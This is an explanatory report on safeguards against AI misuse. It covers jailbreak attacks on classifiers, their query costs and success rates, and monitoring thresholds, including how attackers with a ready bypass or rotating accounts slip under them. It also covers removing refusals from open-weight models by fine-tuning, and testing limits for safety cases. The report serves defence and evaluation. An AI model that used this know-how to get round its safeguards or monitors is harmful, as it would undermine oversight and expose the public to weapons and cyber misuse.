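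Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, propose tracking each user's progress toward a harmful project across conversations. Experts write a checklist of the components such a project needs. The system ticks off each component a user obtains and flags the user once enough of the list is complete. Harmless conversations don't change the record, so they can't dilute it. The method covers only projects for which someone has written a checklist, and it assumes each user uses only one account.

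*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a service can't link an attacker's accounts, a monitor that sees only the requests can't reliably stop the attacker without blocking many harmless users. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes a way to link requests across conversations but recommends using it only to decide what to review, partly because the company would have to keep and search people's past conversations.

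### The UK institute's automated attack

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks for two of the best-defended systems in public use. The institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* gives the attack's budgets and its scores on biological misuse questions not used in its search. The scores measure how many of the required technical details the answers contained.

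| Safeguard | Queries | Cost | Average score | Best score in 50 tries per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | about 660,000 | about $330 | 25.5% | 39.9% |
| OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 | about 800,000 | about $210 | 75.6% | 94.3% |

With some basic prompting added, the scores against Anthropic's system rose to 68% on average and 80.4% at best.

Each query costs a twentieth of a cent or less, which is too little to deter an attacker. The number of queries is a much bigger obstacle, since one account sending 100 a day would need 18 years to send 660,000. The search is also easy to notice. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, reports that it "incurs many flags". The OpenAI test used accounts exempt from bans, and the institute expects that a company would probably ban an ordinary account for so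 many flags. The result therefore shows that the classifiers could not withstand the search by themselves, but it does not show that an outsider could have completed it.

Suppose half of the 660,000 queries raise a flag and the company bans an account after 100 flags. The attacker would then use up 3,300 accounts. At $10 each, the accounts would cost $33,000, a hundred times as much as the queries. That cost would deter many individuals, but some reseller networks that Anthropic has found ran several times as many accounts as this attack would need.

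The attack also took skill. The institute spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added measures against it. But the institute doubts that better classifiers alone can solve the problem, because the attack is a general search method, not a single flaw to patch. It recommends monitoring exchanges in batches instead of relying on judgments of single exchanges.

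### How many harmless users look suspicious

Counting flags over time also gives harmless users more chances to look suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues found that their final classifier system would have refused 0.05% of real traffic. Suppose a company flags harmless queries at that rate, the flags fall at random, and a user sends 1,000 harmless queries a month. That user would get half a flag a month on average, and the chance of getting five or more in a month is about 0.017%. Among 100 million such users, about 17,000 would get five or more flags each month.

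The table compares thresholds for reviewing an account. The attacker in the last column makes 1,000 attempts in the month, and each has a 1% chance of raising a flag.

| Flags that trigger a review (illustrative) | Harmless users reviewed, out of 100 million | Chance of reviewing the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 39 million | over 99.99% |
| 3 or more | 1.4 million | 99.7% |
| 5 or more | 17,000 | 97% |
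| 10 or more | almost certainly none | 54% |

If the service has 1,000 such attackers, a threshold of five flags catches about 970 of them, and about one in 19 accounts under review belongs to an attacker. With a threshold of one flag, the share would be about one in 39,000. Waiting for five flags therefore makes review practical. At 15 minutes each, reviewing all 18,000 accounts would be full-time work for about 28 people. But a company that banned people automatically after five flags would be wrong 18 times out of 19.

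A monitor's overall accuracy does not show this problem. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that a key measure is how many attacks a monitor catches at a chosen false-positive rate, since companies can tolerate stopping or escalating only a small fraction of harmless traffic.

### Why flags cluster on biologists and security researchers

In practice, flags cluster around certain users and topics. A classifier for biological weapons learns to flag the subjects and terms that appear in harmful requests, and a virologist may use the same terms all day. A security researcher testing a client's defences may need the same code as a criminal. One wrongly flagged question also tends to lead to several flags, because people ask follow-up questions about the same thing.

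A small group of users can therefore make up most of the accounts under review. Suppose that one user in a thousand, or 100,000 people, works on hazardous subjects, and that the classifier flags 1% of their harmless queries. They would receive only about 2% of all flags, yet about 97,000 of them would reach five flags in a month, nearly six times as many as the 17,000 who would do so by chance. They would each have as many flags as an attacker, and attackers would now make up less than 1% of the accounts under review.

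A reviewer has to consider what the flagged requests say as well as how many there are. Someone searching for a bypass will often send many close variants of one blocked request, whereas a researcher's flagged questions are more likely to differ from one another and fit a recognisable project. A company can also compare a biologist with other biologists instead of with the average user, or ask them to apply for trusted access. It should still do some monitoring of verified biologists, because they include the people best able to use a dangerous answer.

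### Repairing a weakness from one example

A company that catches an attacker can also study the attack and repair the weakness before others use it. The company is exposed for as long as the bypass works, including the time before anyone there notices it. If noticing takes 90 days, cutting the repair time from seven days to one shortens the exposure only from 97 days to 91.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that repair could be fast. The researchers tested how well a company could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing just a few examples. They used six attack strategies and three models, each with a classifier that screened its inputs. A language model wrote 1,000 variations for each strategy, based on the examples, and the researchers retrained the classifier on these and on harmless queries.

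With one example of each strategy, the attack success rate fell more than 240-fold for further attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold for variants not used in training. Refusals of harmless queries rose only slightly. The average attack success rate after retraining was about 1.3% with the generated variations and 12% without them.

A 15-fold reduction that applied evenly to every attempt would only delay a persistent attacker. The researchers had also chosen the variants in advance, so no attacker was adapting to the retrained classifier. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a company repairs its safeguards may be able to exploit the method's weaknesses.

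### Later tests of fast repair

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested a classifier that retrains on inputs that look different from its earlier training data. Against new kinds of jailbreak, the classifier reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, although the hardest kind took 38.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on real traffic of an automated repair system that the Chinese security company Sangfor uses for a classifier it sells to businesses. Between April and June, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, which the system twice failed to fix. In the six cases studied closely, each repair took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time. Sangfor's staff had needed 40 to 90 hours per threat by hand.

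The repairs made the classifier more accurate, not just stricter. Before one of them, it caught 43% of requests for help with gambling and wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless requests in the same test. Afterwards it caught 99% and wrongly flagged 1.5%.

However, the 16 to 24 hours begin when staff confirm a threat, so they exclude the time it went unnoticed. Ming and colleagues also ran AdaptiveGuard on the six threats. It never started to adapt to two of them, both kinds of misinformation, because the requests looked like ordinary traffic. Sangfor mainly learns about this kind of harmful content from its customers, such as a bank that noticed the gambling requests.

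A repair that stops the original attack can also fail against the next one. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) set AI agents to attack and repair software. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one of these rounds, a test confirmed that the patch had stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the patch and found another way in. A company that runs a classifier on its own servers should be in a better position, because outsiders can't read the classifier and each probe may raise a flag. But the company still needs to test a repair against new attacks as well as the one that prompted it.

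### A model of testing and repair

A company that keeps finding and repairing weaknesses might hope to run out of them. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, a paper from October, work out when that would happen. They assume that in every round of testing, each attack that still works has at least some fixed chance ε of discovery. They also assume that the company repairs whatever it discovers by the next round, and that no later update undoes a repair. If there are N possible attacks, then after t rounds:

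P(at least one attack still works) ≤ N × (1 − ε)^t

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the company eventually stops every attack, though this can take a long time. If there are a million possible attacks and each has a 1% chance of being discovered per round, the company has at least a 99% chance of having stopped them all after about 1,840 rounds, which takes five years at one round a day or 35 years at one a week.

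Patching is much faster when each repair stops a whole family of attacks. Suppose each round reveals one attack, drawn at random from a million. If each repair stops only that attack, stopping all of them takes about 14.4 million rounds on average. If the attacks fall into 1,000 equal families and each repair stops a whole family, it takes about 7,500 rounds.

The guarantee is weaker if the number of possible attacks keeps growing, for example because a new model accepts longer inputs or can use new tools. The company will still stop any particular attack eventually, but at any moment some other attack may work, and a persistent attacker needs only one.

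Sangfor's system retrains on examples of all the earlier threats, and after six rounds it still performed well on every one, so the repairs mostly lasted. Assuming that attacks will be discovered looks less safe than assuming that repairs will last. An attack that looks like ordinary traffic may have no chance of setting off an automatic detector, in which case more rounds of the same testing won't find it.

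### When an attacker gives up

Majumdar and Chavan then let the attacker decide whether searching is worthwhile. They use a *Stackelberg game*, in which one side commits to a plan and the other responds to it. The defender first chooses how fast to discover weaknesses, m, and how fast to repair them after a successful attack, μ. The attacker then chooses how much effort, a, to spend on the search. If r is how productive each unit of effort is, the attacker finds the weakness first with probability

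P(attacker finds it first) = ra/(ra + m)

A successful attack lasts 1/μ on average and earns the attacker v per unit of time, so it is worth v/μ. The first small unit of effort raises the chance of success by about r/m and costs c. It is therefore worth making only if (r/m) × (v/μ) is greater than c. Further effort brings diminishing returns, so the attacker gives up entirely when

m × μ ≥ vr/c

In the model's illustrative baseline, the right-hand side is 4, the defender's rates of discovery and repair are both 1, and the attacker has a 50% chance of success. Doubling either rate cuts this chance to 29%, and doubling the repair rate also halves the length of each successful attack. Doubling both rates makes the attacker give up.

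The defender may not want to pay for that. In one of the paper's numerical examples, two budgets leave the attacker with the same 58% chance of success. One pays only for discovery and the other for discovery and repair. The expected time under attack is 0.58 units with the first and 0.25 with the second, so repair can reduce the damage even when it doesn't make success less likely.

This benefit depends on the attacker gaining more the longer a bypass stays open, as a criminal who runs scams through a model would. Someone who wants a single dangerous answer gets its full value, V, at once. The condition for giving up then becomes m ≥ Vr/c, which doesn't depend on how quickly the defender patches the bypass. To prevent this kind of harm, the defender has to find the weakness before the attacker does.

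### Paying outsiders to find bypasses first

Companies can find bypasses faster by getting outsiders to report them. A *bounty programme* pays for reports, while a *disclosure programme* gives people a way to make them, with or without payment. In September 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute supported both. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that they saw the bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic as a possible way to keep safeguards effective after release. According to Professional Security, they also warned that a company should have sound processes for handling reports before starting a programme.

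By August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave could find definite routes for reporting jailbreaks at only those two companies. Both run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic also has a programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without signing such an agreement and publish the findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic.

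Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and included evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google has said that disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, pointing to methods that can block a whole class of attacks after seeing a few examples. Sangfor's repairs support their view, although a small classifier is easier to retrain than the model it protects.

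Some secrecy is necessary, since publishing a working jailbreak before it is fixed would help attackers. But the same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and the confidentiality agreements leave it unclear whether the finder may warn a second company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave prefer a limited embargo, during which every affected company learns of the problem and has time to fix it. FLARE-AI, a tool university researchers released in July 2026, sends reports to a centre that has coordinated software repairs in this way since 1988, but it will help only if AI companies respond.

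### What detection misses

Like bans, batch-level monitoring is much weaker against someone who already has a bypass. Suppose an attacker buys a universal jailbreak and uses it for 20 requests, each with a 1% chance of raising a flag. The attacker has an 18% chance of raising at least one flag, but less than one chance in 700,000 of raising five, the threshold that catches 97% of the searchers in the earlier example. A company can review every user who raises even one flag on the most dangerous subjects, but then it has to review many more scientists too.

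The seller probably had to search for the jailbreak, so the company may still be able to stop the buyer. If it notices the search and fixes the weakness before the sale, the jailbreak won't work for the buyer. This doesn't help if the seller developed the jailbreak somewhere the company can't see.

A bypass that works the first time leaves no failed attempts to find. If the classifier classified the exchange as harmless, there is no flag either. The company might discover the bypass later by checking stored exchanges with a better classifier, and could then fix the weakness before another attacker uses it.

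A correct flag doesn't help if the attacker gets every answer they need before anyone reviews the account. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may not be enough where a single answer can do serious harm. A company could hold back answers on the most dangerous subjects until someone has reviewed them, but legitimate researchers would then wait hours for replies they now get in seconds.

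## Downloadable models and providers with weaker safeguards

Rate limits, account bans, monitoring and added classifiers all run on servers that a company controls. They can protect a *closed* model, which CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) defines as one available only through the developer's own chatbot or programming interface. Anyone can download the *weights* of an open-weight model, the billions of numbers set during training, and run the model on their own hardware. The developer cannot monitor what they do with it or cut off their access. Someone refused by a well-protected closed model can therefore turn to a downloaded one, or to another company with weaker safeguards.

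### What a download takes away

The basic formula assumes that attackers face no penalty for retrying and that the defender learns nothing from their attempts. Both assumptions are doubtful for a public service, but they hold almost exactly when the attacker runs a private copy of the model. In the earlier illustration, an attacker needed about 10,000 attempts and 101 accounts to find a bypass, and a private copy would remove only the need for accounts.

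Attackers who download a model often don't need many attempts, because they can change the model itself. Refusal training only adjusts the weights, and an attacker can adjust them again by fine-tuning on a small set of examples. One skilled person can do this and post a model that no longer refuses for everyone else to download. The CTC Sentinel article, which covers misuse by terrorists, discusses this problem under the name "abliteration".

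The developer can't repair or recall downloaded copies. It can release a safer version, but an attacker will keep the old one. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the attacker gives up only if the defender's discovery rate multiplied by its repair rate is high enough. For a downloaded copy the repair rate is zero, so finding weaknesses faster never makes the attacker give up.

A fair safety test has to allow for this difference. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, since a motivated attacker could do the same. The models' own refusals can also differ greatly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the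 nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test.

A closed model loses some of its protection if the company lets customers fine-tune it. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) found that the safeguards of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku were as easy to remove as those of the open-weight DeepSeek-R1. But a company can screen the examples customers submit for fine-tuning and can withdraw the service.

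### An old jailbreak that still worked

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The model refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism, but the three attacks FAR.AI then tried succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain.

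| Attack | Overall success rate | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak for an older model | 100% | about 15 minutes |
| Second attack | 99.6% | about 45 minutes |
| Third attack | 99.6% | about 150 minutes |

The 15-minute attack needed almost no skill. Someone had posted it on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new one. The other two attacks didn't require machine learning expertise, but professional model testers developed them, so a novice might have taken longer.

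At these rates, the attacker rarely needs to retry. If each request has an independent 99.6% chance of success, 20 requests in a row will all succeed 92% of the time. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers were still useful.

The researchers attacked the model through DeepSeek's official service, where the company could have blocked a jailbreak that was already public, so that lapse can't be blamed on open weights. But the jailbreak will still work on every downloaded copy even if DeepSeek blocks it on its service. FAR.AI's similar result for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November suggests that the weakness isn't unique to DeepSeek. In the December 2025 talk on the UK AI Security Institute's work, Davies said open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

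### The price of breaking four closed models

Closed models differ greatly too. For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, which FAR.AI launched in July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested four companies' flagship models with 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in any one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it failed on more than half.

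The cost to break a model is the amount spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200, if one exists |
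| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200, if one exists |

An attacker who needs only one jailbreak would pay a somewhat different price. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for someone who screens combinations one at a time and stops after confirming that one is reliable. Depending on the domain, it was $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, leaving out biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* nevertheless describes the $58 attack on Grok as getting harmful information in every domain.)

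The biology result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the test could easily have missed a real universal jailbreak. People who checked a sample of answers found that the automatic grader had missed a third of the real successes in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average and fall short of the 75% threshold. The threshold could still be reached, since ten expert combinations passed it against the older Grok 4.3. The estimate of a third is also uncertain because it comes from only 60 successes.

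For the two models that resisted the attack, the $14,200 is a statistical lower bound. Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that, if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker using their method would have to spend at least that much to find it. But finding none in 1,000 random combinations is compatible with up to about 0.3% of combinations working, or 300,000 out of 100 million.

The figure also depends on how the attacker searches. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because they cost too much to run at this scale, though Timm and colleagues note that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The UK AI Security Institute's adaptive automated search had beaten an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers for about $330 in queries. On the other hand, FAR.AI assumed that the attacker already had the toolkit and counted only the price of using the models, not the cost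 of accounts lost to bans.

The July round appears to be the only one so far. In a more recent public competition, which Gray Swan ran from November 16 to 27, the share of attempts that succeeded still varied widely across 24 models, from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of breaking the Nemotron model within about six attempts.

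### Why the weakest provider matters most

FAR.AI argues that an attacker who gets a refusal will probably try other models until they give up, get caught or find one whose safeguards fail. Because the attacker needs only one success, public safety then depends mostly on the weakest system the attacker can reach, whichever company provides it.

Suppose four companies offer models that could all help with the same attack. An attacker has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards at each of three companies and a 90% chance at the fourth. If the outcomes are independent, an attacker who tries all four has a 90.3% chance of succeeding at least once. If the three careful companies each cut their rate to 0.1%, the overall chance falls only to 90.0%. If the fourth company instead matches the other three at 1%, it falls to 3.9%. A company that already has strong safeguards may therefore do more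 good by sharing its methods with a weak competitor than by improving its own safeguards further.

This assumes that attackers look for the model with the weakest safeguards. Many won't, so protecting the most popular models still helps. Each closed service an attacker tries also gives a company another chance to notice them, until they switch to a downloaded model they run themselves.

Companies can fix weak safeguards on their closed models. According to FAR.AI, every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and other developers already run defences against each class. FAR.AI has turned those defences into a minimum standard that governments could require when they buy AI systems.

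A standard for hosted services doesn't affect downloaded models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that policymakers in Washington debated a ban on open weights during the summer and decided against it. A US ban wouldn't have removed existing copies or stopped Chinese developers from releasing new models. It would also have harmed legitimate users considerably. Mozilla, which supports open models, gives the example of East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone without a signal.

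### How much time a strong safeguard buys

The weakest-provider argument also assumes that the least protected system is capable enough to give the attacker the help they want. If only the most advanced models can give that help, and their safeguards hold, the attacker has to wait until a less protected model catches up.

Most current estimates put that wait at three to seven months for open-weight models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match earlier scores of the best closed ones. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's new Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla cites the research group Epoch AI, which puts the average at about four months. The UK AI Security Institute had earlier put the gap at four to eight months and found that it had narrowed over two years.

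The gap between open-weight and closed models seems wider for hacking than for general ability. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

The UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model that Moonshot AI released in July, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best US models completed 28.5. On 41 tasks involving real flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, it never gained full control of the target, whereas the best models did so on 20 tasks on average. The testers had switched off the US models'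 outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that its weights are now public.

Retrying can make up for some of a model's weakness. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten tries, whereas the two best closed models did so in six and seven. If each try has an independent 10% chance of success, ten tries give an attacker a 65% chance of at least one success, about the same as a single try with either closed model. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so failed tries would have worse consequences for a real attacker. Retrying wouldn't help with a task that the model can't do at all.

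Safeguards on closed models restrict access to a dangerous ability only until open-weight models catch up. If closed models gain an ability in January and open-weight models are six months behind, anyone can have it without safeguards from about July, even though closed models will be able to do more by then. Six months can still be very useful in cybersecurity, because software companies can use the closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. Preparing for a new biological threat usually takes longer, so the same delay probably helps less there.

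### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

Developers can try to remove dangerous material from the training data. This could work even for a copy that someone runs privately, because a model can't output information it never learned, however many times someone asks.

The leading experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which used a multi-stage filter to remove text on dual-use biology from the training data, then trained models on what was left. The models did as well as unfiltered ones on general tests but poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a filtered 6.9-billion-parameter model from this work as ten times more robust to such fine-tuning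 than the best safeguards added after training.

Those numbers are less reassuring when converted to computing time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a model of that size on 300 million tokens would take about 12 billion billion operations. A single modern AI chip running at 400 trillion operations a second could do that in about nine hours. Larger models would need more computation, and an attacker would also have to find suitable text and know how to use it. Filtering may stop a novice, but it would only slow down a well-funded laboratory.

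Filtering also removes a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the target material, but only 44% of what it removed was target material. It removed over 8% of the training data, so at least 4.5% of the data was harmless text lost by mistake. *Shaping capabilities* reduces this loss by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, because a mostly useful document may contain only a few dangerous passages. According to *DETER* (2026), token filtering works better as models get larger and, given enough computing power, still works when some labels are wrong.

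Another approach, *knowledge localization*, keeps the dangerous material in the training data but steers what the model learns from it into a separate set of weights, which the developer deletes before release. Its main advantage is that knowledge from dangerous text the developer failed to label tends to end up in the same weights. *DETER* reports that one such method can outperform filtering when labels are imperfect. The paper proposes a different method, which suppresses the knowledge during training in a way that also makes it harder for the model to learn later.

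None of these methods stops a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that a model good at learning from its input can regain removed knowledge through the prompt. An attacker who already has the right documents could use the model to interpret them. Filtering will probably work better for biology than for cybersecurity, because much of what a model needs to attack software is ordinary programming knowledge.

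### Making safeguards harder to strip out

Developers can also leave the knowledge in the model and try to make its safeguards resist fine-tuning. This approach, called *tamper resistance*, is meant to make removing a safeguard cost nearly as much as training the model again. Results so far fall well short of that goal. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that *unlearning*, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, has tended to hide it instead. Researchers have broken leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

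Defences against tampering also tend to do worse in outside tests than their developers claim. *TamperBench* (2026), which tests 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, notes that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. In tests by other researchers, the best defences have lasted only several hundred. One reason may be that the original tests used weak attacks. *DETER* cites evidence that stronger fine-tuning settings can greatly reduce the durability reported in earlier studies, so it tuned the attacker's settings before measuring its own method.

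No safeguard on a downloaded model is sure to last, so a developer can assume that attackers will remove them all and measure what the model could do without them. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that this version did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's threshold for high risk. The fine-tuned version added at most a little biological capability compared with other open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

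This test assumes that every attempt to bypass a safeguard succeeds, so its result doesn't depend on how often the safeguard fails. However, the result depends on the testers' skill at fine-tuning, and someone may find a better method after the release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the model. Few developers seem to run such tests. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model with reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

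## How reliable safeguards must be for a deployment safety case

The developer of a downloadable model can plan for every safeguard to fail. If a company that keeps a dangerous model on its own servers assumed this, it would never release the model, so it has to argue that its safeguards are reliable enough. It could set a maximum failure rate and test whether the safeguards meet it, but the rate may have to be so low that no practical test could confirm it. Some researchers therefore base the argument on how much effort a bypass takes.

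### A direct reliability target

Suppose people make a million serious attempts a year to get dangerous help from a model, and the company wants at most a 1% chance that any of them succeeds. If the attempts are independent, then by the basic formula, the safeguards' chance of failing on each attempt must be no more than about one in 100 million.

The company also has to show that its safeguards are this good. A safeguard with failure chance p passes all of n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This drops to 5% when np is about 3, so n tests without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate above about 3/n (the *rule of three*). To rule out rates above one in 100 million, the company needs about 300 million tests without a failure. If one test fails, it needs about 474 million in total.

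Red-teamers attacked Anthropic's production-grade classifiers with 198,000 queries. At their pace, 300 million queries would take about 1,300 people a year of full-time work. Even if the red-teamers had found no vulnerability, their queries would have ruled out only failure rates above about one in 66,000.

The target depends heavily on the invented inputs. With 1,000 serious attempts a year instead of a million, the company would need only 300,000 tests, which is feasible. The calculation also treats every bypass as a disaster. If only one bypass in a thousand led to serious harm, the company could accept a failure rate a thousand times higher, and 300,000 tests would again be enough.

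### What engineers learned from aircraft software

Aircraft engineers faced the same problem when planes began to depend on software. They usually aim for no more than one crash-causing failure per billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that no practical amount of testing could confirm such a rate. By the rule of three, confirming it would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one copy of the software, or 342 years for a thousand copies running at once.

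Butler and Finelli also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program and using a majority vote to override any version that fails. As with layers of classifiers, the gain depends on the versions failing independently. Engineers would have to prove this independence, and measuring how rarely the versions fail together takes as much testing as before. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

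Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They worked out how much confidence a failure-free record gives someone who knows nothing else about a system. If the system has run for t hours without failing, it has about an even chance of lasting another t hours. More generally, its chance of lasting another s hours is about t/(t + s).

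If the calculation counts attempts instead of hours, a company that wants a 99% chance of no bypass in the next million attempts must first see about 99 million attempts without one. That is far more than anyone has tested, but it is less than 300 million because the calculation averages over all possible failure rates instead of ruling out the high ones with 95% confidence.

Littlewood and Strigini also looked at other evidence, such as good development practice, experience with similar systems and mathematical proof, and found that none of it could justify such extreme claims. Such evidence would probably help even less with a language model, because a proof needs an exact definition of what the system must never do, and nobody has written one for "harmful answer".

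### Why attackers make testing harder

Aircraft engineers can record the conditions planes meet and base their tests on them. AI safeguards face attackers, who change their inputs whenever someone finds a weakness. A safeguard might fail once in 100 million attempts one day and on nearly every attempt the next because somebody posted a universal jailbreak. No number of tests drawn from the first day's inputs would have predicted the second day's failure rate.

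A large number of tests can also provide little evidence if many of them are variations on the same methods. Suppose a program makes 300 million attempts by trying 300,000 variations on each of 1,000 methods, and the variations on a method all succeed or all fail. These attempts provide only as much evidence as 1,000 independent tests. If none succeeds, they can rule out only failure rates above 0.3%.

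The safeguards also change, and strictly, each new model or retrained classifier needs its own tests. A company that repairs its classifiers every day would never finish the 300 million tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) identifies the fast pace of development as one reason safeguards are hard to evaluate under realistic conditions.

But the direct target may be stricter than safety requires, because it is based on the million attempts regardless of how much effort they take. An attacker who needs 60 answers and must work a day for each may give up long before getting them all.

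### Measuring how much effort a bypass takes

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical company could argue that its AI assistant keeps expected yearly harm below a chosen threshold. The argument covers *novices*, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A project counts as a misuse attempt only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks.

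Specialists write a set of requests that represent what a novice would need to ask. A red team then tries to get them answered. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an assistant without safeguards). For each tester, the company plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards. The curve climbs slowly if the tester has to find a new bypass for every request. If the tester finds a universal jailbreak, the curve stays flat during the search and then rises steeply.

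The testers should do at least as well as real novices would, so the company hires contractors with a record of breaking safeguards, pays them bonuses for success, and also runs a public bounty. The contractors shouldn't own shares in the company, since they would then profit from a release. The company also makes the testers' task easier than a novice's by letting them start with whichever requests look easiest and showing them a score each time they submit an answer.

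The company measures the delay caused by account bans separately. If it banned testers during the main evaluation, they would spend much of their time opening accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks, and the results would vary more by chance. Instead, it tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time. To set the penalty, another team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that testers can't use. If replacing an account takes three days, the company adds 12 days to the recorded time of a tester who would have lost four accounts.

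In the example, the company retrains its safeguards every 24 hours. A tester with a working jailbreak could get every request in the test fulfilled before the next repair, but a novice can use at most about three answers a day. The evaluation therefore also triggers a repair after every three fulfilled requests.

Finally, the company combines the testers' curves and extends them to estimate how long attackers would take to get any number of answers. The estimate has the same risks as any forecast from a small sample.

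### From effort to risk

The next step converts this time into expected harm. Clymer and colleagues define the uplift U as the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant at all:

U = R_post − R_none

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

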